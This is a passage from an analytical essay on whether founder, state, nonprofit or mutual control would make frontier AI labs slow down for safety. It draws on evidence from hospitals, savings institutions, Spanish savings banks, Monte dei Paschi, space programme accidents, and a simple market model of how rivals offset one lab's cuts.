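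DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the lab with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, the lab had still taken no money from outside investors. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, and that the lab was held back by the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. With no outside investors to satisfy, he could give the models away and ignore revenue for a time.

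Freedom from investors let Liang take his time, and he seems to have used it to improve quality. Press reports in mid-2025 said he had put off R1's successor because he was unhappy with its performance, and that trouble with chips had added to the delay. There is little sign that he was as patient about safety. In September 2025 the US government's centre for testing AI models reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to trick into obeying harmful requests than leading American models. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but other testers had found similar weaknesses in R1.

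### Has a founder slowed a lab down?

The best example of slowness at a founder-controlled company is Google before ChatGPT, when its founders held about half the votes. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but kept it from the general public. Managers told staff that a company with Google's reputation had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Family firms are similarly protective of their names. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google rushed out Bard, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work, returned to meetings about how to respond. Google's earlier caution may have owed more to its search advertising business, which chatbots threatened, than to who held the votes.

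Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. Such a policy could reduce misuse but would not directly affect how fast Meta builds its models.

Some people hope that a founder's power will itself limit risk-taking. A founder with a majority of the votes could stop a dangerous project immediately without persuading any investors, which no chief executive who answers to dispersed shareholders is free to do. But the founder would have to become convinced of the danger and then act on it. Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues (2025), in *Are family owners willing to risk "rocking the boat"?*, propose that owners' appetite for risk depends partly on whether they see the world as fixed or as something they can change. Musk's remark, quoted by Friedman, that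 AI is happening with or without him suggests that he sees its arrival as fixed.

In March 2023, after years of warning about AI, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month.

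## State-owned companies

In most countries, the government owns some of the banks, railways, power companies or oil producers. Founders and foundations can run out of money, but a government can tax, borrow or change the law to keep its company going. It also has more reason than any private owner to consider harm to outsiders, since its own voters would be among the victims. Whether it does so depends on the ministers and officials who control the company.

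### Ministers, officials and the soft budget constraint

Politicians want things from a company that shareholders don't, such as new jobs before an election or a factory in a poor region. They usually leave officials or appointed managers to run it. An official who approves a project that fails may face an inquiry, but rejecting a good project rarely has consequences for the official. *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises* (Belloc, 2014) reviews the research on this and describes how bureaucracy makes companies timid. Managers who face penalties for breaking procedure tend to avoid projects for which no procedure exists.

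Easy money can have the opposite effect. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed in the 1970s that socialist factories kept operating however much they lost, because the state covered the losses. He used the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that someone, usually a government, will pay an organisation's debts. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other situations in which people can't commit in advance to a decision they will later want to reverse.

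Suppose a government has spent $10 billion on a state lab's new model. The project is late and needs another $6 billion to produce a model worth $8 billion. Nobody would have approved spending $16 billion to get $8 billion. But the first $10 billion is gone, so the government gains $2 billion by paying the rest. Managers who expect this have little reason to avoid bad projects. The government could promise never to rescue them, but they know that keeping the promise would cost it $2 billion.

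Belloc accepts that managers of state-owned companies may take reckless gambles. But he argues that the causes are soft budgets, corruption and political interference, which often accompany state ownership but are not an inevitable part of it. These problems can also arise without state ownership. For example, a private AI lab that a government considers essential to national defence could also expect a rescue.

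### Steady factories and reckless banks

Outside banking, state ownership seems to be linked more often with caution than with excessive risk-taking. *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) covers 381 companies in 57 countries that governments had recently privatised, often keeping some of the shares. Companies took less risk when the state kept a larger stake, and more risk when foreign owners held a larger stake.

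*Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (2011), a working paper by Boubakri and colleagues, estimates the effect in a smaller sample of 190 companies. It measures risk by how much a company's return on assets varied over four years. The estimated variation was 4.1 percentage points where the state kept 13% of the shares and 2.6 points where it kept 65%, which is 37% lower. (The paper reports a 58% fall because it divides the gap by the lower figure.) Returns also varied about 39% less at companies with a current or former politician on the board. The researchers think governments discourage risky investment to protect jobs and wages. The effect of state ownership was stronger in countries where governments were more likely to seize companies' assets, perhaps because managers there expected to lose the gains if a risky investment succeeded.

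Like the studies of foundations, this one measures only financial risk. More than a quarter of the companies were utilities, and several were monopolies, whose profits are usually steady. The study also leaves out banks.

Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that privatised banks in 45 countries took more risk when the state had kept a larger stake. The link was stronger during the global financial crisis. They attribute it partly to soft budgets, meaning that banks expect the state to cover their losses, and partly to politicians' use of banks for their own purposes.

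Germany's Landesbanken are regional banks owned mainly by state governments and local savings banks. They began as lenders for regional development and later competed with private banks in international finance. The states guaranteed their debts until July 2005, and several of the banks borrowed heavily at low rates before the guarantee ended. They had few profitable local uses for the money, so they bought foreign securities, including many that depended on American mortgages.

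Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, cite a count by Germany's official economic advisers in which the Landesbanken held 21% of the country's banking assets and made 43% of its write-downs between January 2007 and May 2008. Among the largest German banks, they found that the state-owned ones lost two to three times as much as the private ones up to September 2008, allowing for size. (The paper also gives the difference as 73% to 110%, on a logarithmic scale.) Taxpayers had to rescue four banks that the state owned wholly or partly.

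Hau and Thum blame the supervisory boards, which are meant to oversee a bank's managers. In their data on the careers of 593 board members, 21% of the owners' representatives at private banks had worked in American financial markets, compared with under 3% at state-owned banks. Banks with less experienced boards lost more. To test whether inexperience was the cause, they used the number of politicians and senior officials on each board, which the owners decide for reasons unrelated to the bank's losses.

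That check doesn't rule out soft budgets, because a bank with more politicians on its board may also expect a more generous rescue. The public owners of the Landesbanken put almost €9 billion into them between 1991 and 2005. WestLB lost nearly €4 billion in 2003, and four years later its owners were guaranteeing a new set of bad investments. Private ownership didn't protect Hypo Real Estate, which had ordinary shareholders and needed one of the largest rescues in Germany, mostly after the period the study covers. Spanish savings banks with regional politicians on their boards also had a crisis.

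A ministry that took over an AI lab would have the same difficulty as the Landesbanken's owners, since few of its officials could judge whether a model was dangerous. Experience doesn't seem to fix this quickly. Hau, Radach and Thum's later update, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, found that German bank boards had become only slightly more competent despite new laws, and that public banks still lagged.

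### Research under state ownership

A state that cares little about quick profit might let its scientists follow their curiosity. *Leviathan as an inventor* (Lazzarini, Mesquita and colleagues, 2021) compared the patents of 274 partly or mostly state-owned multinationals with those of 247 similar private companies from 1997 to 2012. Under certain conditions, the state-owned companies patented more often and their inventions were more original. Later inventors cited both groups' patents about equally.

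In INSEAD Knowledge's *Can State and Shareholder Capitalism Combine?*, Felipe Monteiro, one of the researchers, attributes the result to the freedom scientists have when their employer isn't pressing for quick returns. They prefer breaking new ground to improving existing products. The advantage shrank where governments could easily interfere, for instance by giving top jobs to well-connected people. Interference did less damage in industries that depend heavily on invention, such as drugs and telecommunications, which suggests that a state-owned AI lab might keep much of the advantage.

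Political control also mattered in Europe. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2019), in *Innovation at SOEs*, found that listed companies with state owners spent more on research than privately owned ones, because banks lent to them more readily. Those with politically appointed managers, or under politicians who were worried about elections, spent no more than privately owned ones. State-owned companies also got fewer patents for each dollar they spent on research.

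Selling a company to private owners seems to make its research more productive. Belloc cites studies in which newly privatised companies spent less on research but produced more and better patents for the money. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and Wu, 2017) found that Chinese companies innovated more after the state sold them, and that the increase was largest in cities that protected patents well. The likely reason is that private owners can keep the profits from an invention only if the courts stop others from copying it. *State Ownership and Firm R&D Performance*, a study of listed Chinese companies, found that state-owned companies' patents were worth less money than other companies' but did not differ significantly in scientific value.

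State ownership may hold back products more than discoveries. That would make it less useful for slowing AI, because a new training method can spread to every lab within months, even if the lab that found it never builds a good product.

### Racing without shareholders

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon through government programmes, with no shareholders choosing the goal or the date. President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal. The cabin was filled with high-pressure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

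Investigators of the Apollo 1 fire found serious faults in design and workmanship but never established what started it. The official review concentrated on engineering and management, and how much the deadline contributed is still a matter of opinion. The flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule".

Three months later the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although all three uncrewed Soyuz test missions had gone badly wrong. A solar panel failed to open in orbit, and Komarov died when the parachutes failed on the way down. According to a popular account, engineers had listed 203 faults before the flight, and Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, had tried to get it postponed. Much of that story depends on one former KGB officer's memory, and historians doubt it. They also disagree about how hard Soviet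 leaders pushed for a launch before the May Day holiday.

After these accidents, neither country launched a crew until October 1968. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, sooner than planned. The lunar lander was behind schedule, which left NASA with a spare flight, and American intelligence had reported that the Soviets might soon fly around the Moon themselves. Historians differ on how much the report influenced the decision.

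The best-documented schedule pressure at NASA came after the Moon race had mostly ended. On 28 January 1986, an unusually cold morning, a seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's boosters failed, and seven people died. The presidential commission that investigated devoted a chapter of its report to pressure on the system. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that this effort had strained staff and supplies of spare parts, and that safety procedures had weakened.

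Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected to this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that the managers did so to please a major customer. It found no evidence for the rumour that the White House had wanted the launch before the president's speech that evening. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, they had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal.

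Private contractors with shareholders built much of the equipment for Apollo and the shuttle, so profit was one motive, but the government set the schedules. By 1986 NASA had promised Congress and its satellite customers frequent, cheap flights, and those promises put it under schedule pressure much as a rival would have.

### State money in AI

Governments have put money into AI in several ways, few of which give them control of a frontier lab. In China, a state-backed AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) started in January 2025. In March, China's planning agency announced a venture fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technology. The same month, funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Each city hoped to attract jobs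 and offices, so public investors in the same country were competing.

The Chinese state can also get control rights without paying much for them. In 2021 a state investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has since become one of China's largest AI developers. Like Anthropic's trust, this arrangement separates control rights from cash-flow rights, but it serves a different purpose. The Chinese government uses its seat mainly to influence what people can read and watch.

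The Gulf states have bought a share of AI labs' profits with little control over the labs. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, holds stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It was one of four founding investors in Stargate, the project OpenAI announced in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX helped lead its $30 billion round in February 2026. Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025, which put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. These governments want income that doesn't depend on oil, and data centres at home. Investors with those aims have no obvious reason to ask a lab to slow down, and their money lets it buy more computers.

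In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It accepted no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was staying out. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5%.

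A 5% stake would add little to the government's financial interest in these companies. Federal tax already takes 21% of a profitable company's taxable income, and 5% of the remaining 79% is about another 4%. But the stake would be much more visible than the tax because its value would change with the share price every day. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

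The early release described above, with its 2% risk of a $10 trillion accident, shows how that conflict could work. A government fund with 5% of the lab would expect to gain $2.5 billion and lose $1 billion, so its managers would favour the release. If a quarter of the damage fell on the fund's own country, its citizens would expect to lose $50 billion. The government would have to decide whether its officials should use the fund's figures or the citizens'.

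Altman's version might reduce racing in one way. A government with an equal share in every American lab would be a common owner, like the index funds, with a small financial reason to prefer that the labs not duplicate each other's training runs. But with only 5% of each lab, the government could not impose this preference on founders who hold most of the votes, and it would still want American labs to beat Chinese ones.

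National advantage has been the more prominent aim in public policy. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". The following month, China's cabinet set a target for more than 70% of the country to be using AI devices and agents by 2027. Both governments also worry about safety and have an interest in avoiding a disaster at home, but neither has offered to let the other get ahead.

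State influence can still slow a lab by accident. According to press reports in August 2025, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of American ones, so that China would depend less on foreign suppliers. Trouble with the chips helped delay the model. If China eventually succeeds in reducing that dependence, its labs will be able to go faster.

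### Owning a lab and regulating one

A government can slow down a company it doesn't own. Baidu, a private Chinese technology company, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after new rules on such products had taken effect and regulators had approved it. The rules were largely about political content.

Regulation can also reach more labs than ownership of a single lab. If a government owned one lab and slowed it down, private rivals in the same country could carry on and hire its researchers. A rule would apply to all of them, but only within that country, so slowing the whole field would take some form of coordination between governments. Ownership is faster, since a minister who controls a lab can stop a project without a new law. But the minister can restart it just as quickly and with as little public debate.

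Governments are also lenient with organisations they own. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities in the United States, such as power plants and water utilities. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. One reason for the extra violations may be that fines on a public utility fall on taxpayers or customers, so they deter managers less. Unlike the research on profits and patents, this study is direct evidence about harm to outsiders, and it counts against the second premise.

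The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics complained that it was too sympathetic to the industry to regulate it effectively, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body. The Soviet state designed, owned and inspected its reactors. Its designers had evidence from a 1975 accident near Leningrad that one type could become unstable at low power. They did not fully warn operators, and in 1986 a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl.

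## Nonprofits and mutuals competing with shareholder-owned rivals

The third premise is that controllers who are cautious when left alone will stay cautious when rivals advance. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk lost patience after Eli Lilly overtook the company, but one company can't show what usually happens. American hospitals offer a better test, because nonprofit, government-owned and shareholder-owned hospitals have competed in the same cities for more than half a century. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) reports that just under two-thirds of general hospitals in metropolitan areas are nonprofits, and that the rest are split roughly equally between for-profit and government hospitals.

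A nonprofit hospital may earn a profit but can't distribute it to the people who control the hospital, so like a foundation it has no residual claimant. It also has to decide how much unprofitable work to do. Emergency psychiatric care and treatment of uninsured patients usually lose money. Safety testing at an AI lab is similar, since the lab pays for it and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

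### A payment reform in California

In 1990, Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans, covered only about 80% of what Californian hospitals spent on its patients. Late that year the state began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor people. A hospital qualified only if Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25% of its costs. It then received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed, and the rate rose with that percentage. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million the following year by attracting a few more poor patients. The reform made Medicaid patients profitable but left uninsured patients about as unprofitable as before.

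Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, compared how 397 hospitals responded to new payments for treating Medicaid patients. Duggan found no sign that nonprofits responded less than for-profits, even though nobody at a nonprofit can pocket the gains. Duggan also found no sign that nonprofits spent the new money on better care for the poor, as they might have if they attracted more altruistic managers. Both kinds of private hospital sought out Medicaid patients, and the share of these patients treated in public hospitals fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years. Neither kind sought out the uninsured, and the public hospitals' share of them rose from 38% to 48%.

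For every $100 the programme paid them, for-profit hospitals added $100 to their net worth and nonprofits added $85, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both put most of the money into financial assets, and neither clearly increased spending on equipment, buildings or care. Public hospitals gained nothing, because county governments cut their subsidies by about $100 for every $100 received. Under a soft budget constraint, a government that covers an organisation's losses also takes its gains.

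Nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most other nonprofits, so they may be unusually businesslike. That makes them a fairer comparison for AI labs, which also depend on customers and investors.

In a companion paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more strongly to the reform than other nonprofits did. He concluded that the reason was probably fiercer competition, since a shortage of money did not explain the difference. The nonprofits' boards also varied with the kind of market, which is consistent with for-profit neighbours making a nonprofit more interested in profit. However, for-profit hospitals choose where to open, and some may have picked cities where the nonprofits were already commercially minded.

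### Why nonprofits come to resemble their neighbours

Suppose a nonprofit hospital earns $10 million a year from heart surgery and spends all of it on an emergency psychiatric unit. A for-profit heart clinic opens nearby and takes 40% of the hospital's heart surgery. The hospital now has $6 million for a unit that costs $10 million. It can shrink the unit or add another profitable service to pay for it, and either choice makes it more like the clinic.

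Horwitz and Nichols used nonprofit hospitals' responses to nearby for-profits to work out what the nonprofits are trying to achieve. A hospital that wanted the whole city to have good care would offer more unprofitable services when a for-profit opened nearby, to make up for those the for-profit left out. A hospital whose doctors were quietly taking the profits as salaries and perks would not change its services, because it would already be behaving like a business. A hospital that wanted to provide as much care as it could afford would add profitable services and drop unprofitable ones.

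The evidence fitted the theory that nonprofit hospitals provide what they can afford. Nonprofits in markets with many for-profits were more likely than other nonprofits to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. Government hospitals showed the same pattern more weakly. Nonprofits' profit margins did not differ significantly between markets with many for-profits and markets with few, as one would expect if they spent whatever they had. The researchers couldn't rule out that different kinds of hospital settle in different kinds of city, but several methods gave similar results.

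An AI lab whose controllers cared about the total risk to the world would do more safety work when its rivals did less. The hospitals faced a similar choice and became more like their rivals.

It matters for AI whether nonprofits imitate for-profit rivals because they are short of money or because their attitudes change. If money is the cause, a rich lab can keep its standards. Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines* quotes Horwitz and Nichols as saying that nonprofits with small or negative margins cut relatively unprofitable services after the 2008 stock market collapse. But if Duggan is right that competition changes what boards want, even a lab with plenty of cash would gradually adopt its rivals' priorities.

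Nonprofit hospitals have remained different from for-profits. In a study of more than 30 services at urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000, Horwitz found that for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals specialised according to how profitable the services were. The hospitals' differing goals explained this better than differences in their cost of raising money.

Horwitz and Nichols returned to the question with surveys of urban hospitals from 2014 to 2019 (summarised in Healthcare Economist, 2022). According to Healthcare Dive, for-profits were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for nonprofits and 22.2% for government hospitals. For-profits were much more likely to offer heart surgery, and less likely to offer emergency psychiatry, HIV care or addiction treatment. If government hospitals show how a hospital behaves when it has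 little interest in profit, nonprofits have kept a bit less than half of the difference from for-profits that they could have. This is only a rough guide, because government hospitals also respond to their neighbours.

Restraint can also weaken across a market when one organisation gives it up. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study by Duggan and colleagues of nearly 260 public hospitals that were privatised between 2000 and 2018. The privatised hospitals admitted fewer patients. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, but they too began to admit fewer Medicaid patients.

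How nonprofits choose and reward their leaders may explain some of their behaviour. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that an average nonprofit hospital system has 19.8 directors, compared with 9.0 at a for-profit of similar size. Nonprofit boards usually pick their own new members, who are typically unpaid. A nonprofit with poor financial results is half as likely as a for-profit to be taken over, so its managers have little to fear from outsiders. But their pay still rises with the hospital's profits and has no measurable link to the quality of care or the amount of charity care. Insulating a board does little to change managers' incentives if the board still rewards them for profit.

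### Savings institutions in the United States

American thrifts, or savings institutions, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. Some have shareholders, while others are mutuals, in which the depositors have a claim on anything left over but can't sell it, and seldom vote except by signing their votes over to the managers. Both kinds operate under the same rules, often in the same towns.

Suppose a shareholder-owned thrift has $100 million of assets, funded by $96 million of insured deposits and $4 million of its own capital. It can make a loan to a property developer that has an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $14 million. On average the loan loses $2 million. But if it goes badly, the shareholders lose only their $4 million and the government's deposit insurer pays the other $10 million, so the shareholders gain $3 million on average. The manager of a mutual has no shares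 to profit from the loan and could lose her job if it fails, so she will probably turn it down.

Risk-taking by thrifts is much closer to the problem with AI than the low borrowing of foundation-owned companies is, because when a thrift's gamble fails, most of the loss falls on the deposit insurer, and sometimes on taxpayers.

*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that between 1982 and 1988, when many thrifts failed, profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutuals. When mutuals converted to shareholder ownership, they bought riskier assets and their profits became more variable. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), follows two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted to shareholder ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It paid large sums to its controlling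 shareholders before it failed.

Conversion may not have caused all of the extra risk. A manager who wanted to gamble had a good reason to convert, and regulators who lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts encouraged those thrifts to raise capital by converting. Some comparisons of thrifts before and after conversion have found no significant change.

*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) tested the pattern again on 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5% of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutuals. Part of the gap came from differences in capital, lending and the local economy. After allowing for these, the researchers estimated that an average thrift had a 2.5% chance of failing, and that this would have been 4.4% if every mutual had been shareholder-owned.

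Loans for construction and land development were the only type of lending that predicted failure. Between 2001 and 2006, mutuals increased the share of their assets in these loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than shareholder-owned thrifts, a large gap when the median thrift had only 3.6% of its assets in them. Mutuals still increased these loans as the housing boom went on. This seems to have been partly a response to their rivals' lending, though they may have seen the same opportunities. Mutuals also took less risk on three other measures, although the difference on one disappeared once the researchers accounted for thrifts that had closed or sold themselves during the boom.

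The thrifts most like a trust-controlled AI lab are a group of 67 hybrids. Since 1987, a mutual has been able to set up a holding company that keeps the majority of the shares and sells the rest to outside investors. The holding company usually gives up its dividends, so the outsiders receive the payouts while the mutual keeps control. Only one of the 67 failed. The median hybrid had less capital, more loans to developers and faster growth than the median mutual, but was more cautious than the median shareholder-owned thrift on all three. Balla and colleagues suggest two reasons why outside investment makes a mutual behave more like its shareholder-owned rivals. The mutual has to decide whether to pay out profits or keep them, and it can pay its managers in shares.

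Mutuals may also be careful because they have few ways to raise capital. A mutual that doesn't sell shares through a holding company can add to its capital only by saving its profits, which makes it hard to expand during a boom. If that is why mutuals took less risk, an AI lab could avoid the same restraint by selling shares that carry no control, as Anthropic has done.

### The Spanish savings banks

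The Spanish savings banks, or cajas, are an example of organisations without shareholders that had room to expand. Local governments, churches and welfare societies founded them, some about two centuries ago, to help working people save. Legally they were private foundations with no owners, and they had to keep their profits or spend them on social programmes. A 1985 law gave depositors 44% of the votes on their boards, local governments 40%, founders 11% and employees 5%. The depositors' representatives were chosen by lottery and seldom organised, so the banks' professional managers usually controlled their votes. Politicians had most of the remaining influence.

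For a long time the law restricted each caja to the area around its home. The cajas lobbied for more freedom to compete with commercial banks, and in 1988 the government removed the last geographic limits. *Liberalization, Bank Governance, and Risk Taking* (Illueca, Norden and Udell, 2011) reports that between 1992 and 2004, the cajas' branches in new provinces more than quadrupled while commercial banks closed a fifth of their branches. The cajas' lending grew by about 500%, compared with 300% at the commercial banks. Their loans to property and construction companies were 45 times as large in 2010 as in 1989.

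Illueca and colleagues tested whether expansion made the cajas less careful by matching banks to the accounts of 33,122 companies from 1997 to 2007. They left construction and property companies out of the main comparison so that the housing crash would not drive the results. They rated each company with a standard score on which lower numbers mean a greater risk of bankruptcy. The median was 2.07 for companies that never borrowed from a caja based in another province and 1.78, before the loan, for those that later did, so the cajas were taking on weaker customers.

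The cajas chose even weaker borrowers where politicians had more influence. The regional government had votes on the board at about half of the cajas. The median score of new out-of-province borrowers was 1.73 at these cajas, compared with 1.83 at the others. It was 1.66 when the same party governed both the caja's home region and the borrower's region. But even 1.83 is well below 2.07, so cajas without a regional government on the board also took more risk when they expanded. Other researchers found that the number of politicians on a board made no difference, and that cajas were safer when the chairman had banking experience. Inexperience was also a problem at the German regional banks.

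By July 2011, the Bank of Spain had rescued three cajas (savings banks), and 26 had merged with the help of government money. Commercial banks were cutting back their branches, so competition alone can't explain why the cajas rushed into the boom. The cajas had the chance to grow, and their managers and politicians wanted them to expand.

### Monte dei Paschi

In the early 1990s, the Italian government turned community-owned banks into companies and created nonprofit foundations to hold the shares temporarily. A 1998 law required the foundations to give up control within four years. Many didn't, and VoxEU reported that in 2014 foundations still held more than 20% of the capital of 35 banks. Banks majority-owned by foundations had set aside less money against bad loans than the average Italian bank.

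The best-known of these foundations controlled Monte dei Paschi, a bank in Siena. FIRSTonline cites research finding that local politicians held 60% of the foundation's seats. The foundation chose half of the bank's directors, including its chairman, Giuseppe Mussari, a lawyer with no financial background who had previously chaired the foundation. A nonprofit owner can restrain a bank only if people in the nonprofit are willing to object to the bank's decisions.

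In 2008 the bank paid €9 billion in cash for a rival, Antonveneta, and the foundation backed the €5 billion sale of new shares that helped pay for it, as Cohen (2008) reported in *Monte Paschi Foundation Approves Cap Hike For Antonveneta Buy*. The foundation also bought €490 million of a complicated bond that the bank issued for the purchase, financing it with derivatives. It recorded a €376 million loss on the bond in its 2011 accounts.

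The bank needed more capital in 2011. Fox Business' *Top Monte Paschi investor piled on debt under Treasury's eye* reports that the foundation borrowed to buy its share, partly because the Italian Treasury wanted foundations to support their banks and partly because the foundation would otherwise have lost control. By then about 90% of the foundation's assets were in the bank, and its debts passed €1 billion. In 2012 it couldn't repay them and had to sell shares, which cut its stake from about half to just under 35%. The bank asked taxpayers for €3.9 billion. The MPS Foundation's *Approved the action for liability on Antonveneta vicissitude* says the foundation later resolved to sue some of its former administrators and the advisers on the 2008 deal. FIRSTonline reported that the foundation owned 1.49% of the bank by the time it gave up on buying more shares.

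Like the Spanish olive mills that refused to join a cooperative, the foundation accepted a much higher risk of ruin to keep control. AI labs have mostly avoided this problem, because neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has to buy more shares to keep its power when its lab raises money. A founder whose control depends on owning enough shares still faces it.

### Which conditions an AI lab meets

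Neither the mutual thrifts nor the cajas had shareholders, so the lack of shareholders can't explain why the thrifts were careful and the cajas were not. The table compares them and two AI labs on three other conditions that may have mattered more.

| Organisation | Who chooses the board | Room to grow | What the people in charge gain from growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit hospital | Usually the existing board | Limited by its local market | Managers' pay rises with profits |
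| Mutual thrift | In practice, its managers | Limited to the profits it saves | Little, and they may lose their jobs if it fails |
| Spanish caja | Politicians, and managers who controlled depositors' votes | Very large after 1988 | Influence, and perhaps a national career for politicians |
| Monte dei Paschi | Its foundation, run by local politicians | Large, through takeovers | Political and economic power in Siena |
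| Anthropic | Trustees for four seats, founders for three | Very large, with investors' money | Founders and staff own shares; trustees own none |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Very large, with investors' money | Staff own shares, and the Foundation has 26% |

Both the careful and the careless organisations had boards that no outsider could remove, so that feature doesn't explain much of the difference. What board members want from the organisation seems to matter more. The politicians in Spain and Siena wanted lending and influence in particular places. Anthropic does better here, since no politicians sit on its trust by right and its trustees have no financial interest in growth. But its founders, who stand to gain from growth and also believe it serves their mission, choose three directors.

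Frontier labs' room to grow is much more like that of the cajas after 1988 than that of mutual thrifts. A lab can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single round and sell its models anywhere. No law requires it to stay small or to pay for expansion out of its profits.

Labs probably face stronger competition than any organisation in the table. A for-profit hospital can take patients only from its own area, and moving a patient's care takes effort. A software company can switch AI models in days, and it often uses several at once. Competition could therefore shrink a lab's safety budget faster than it shrank the imaginary hospital's psychiatric unit. Labs with fast-growing revenue can withstand some of this pressure. A lab that has fallen behind and needs new investors is in the position of a nonprofit hospital after the 2008 crash, when such hospitals cut unprofitable services first.

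Staff at both labs also hold shares, so delaying a model may cost them money, and Anthropic's staff have a say in one of the trust's four seats. The trustees are the closest equivalent to the managers of a mutual thrift, because they gain nothing if a gamble succeeds. But a thrift's managers run the bank and can refuse a risky loan themselves, while Anthropic's trustees can act only through directors who meet a few times a year. Those directors would be asking founders, staff and outside investors to give up money they all expect to earn.

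## What rivals do when one lab slows down

Even if Anthropic's directors persuaded everyone to give up the money and held back a dangerous model, another lab might soon release a similar one. The fourth premise is that rivals will not do this, but the trustees have no power over those companies.

### Offset in a market

Economists have studied this kind of reaction since 1838, when Antoine Augustin Cournot described a market in which each company chooses how much to make and the total determines the price. Suppose two labs sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to provide. When each lab makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns a profit of 900. If one lab moved to 29 or 31 while the other stayed at 30, its profit would fall to 899, so neither has a reason to change.

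New trustees at one lab then cut its output from 30 to 20. The rival's best response is to subtract that 20 from 90 and produce half the remainder, which is 35. Total output falls from 60 to 55, so the rival has offset half of the cut. The careful lab's profit drops to 700, and the rival's rises to 1,225.

The more rivals a lab has, the more of its cut they offset, because each of them expands a little. With n rivals, the total across all labs falls by only 1/(n+1) of the cut. That is a third with two rivals and a sixth with five, and a frontier lab has about five.

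The cut can even leave the public worse off. Suppose each unit from the careful lab does 1 unit of harm to outsiders and each unit from its rival does 3. Total harm then rises from 120 to 125 after the cut. With two labs, a cut increases total harm whenever the rival's product is more than twice as harmful as the careful lab's.

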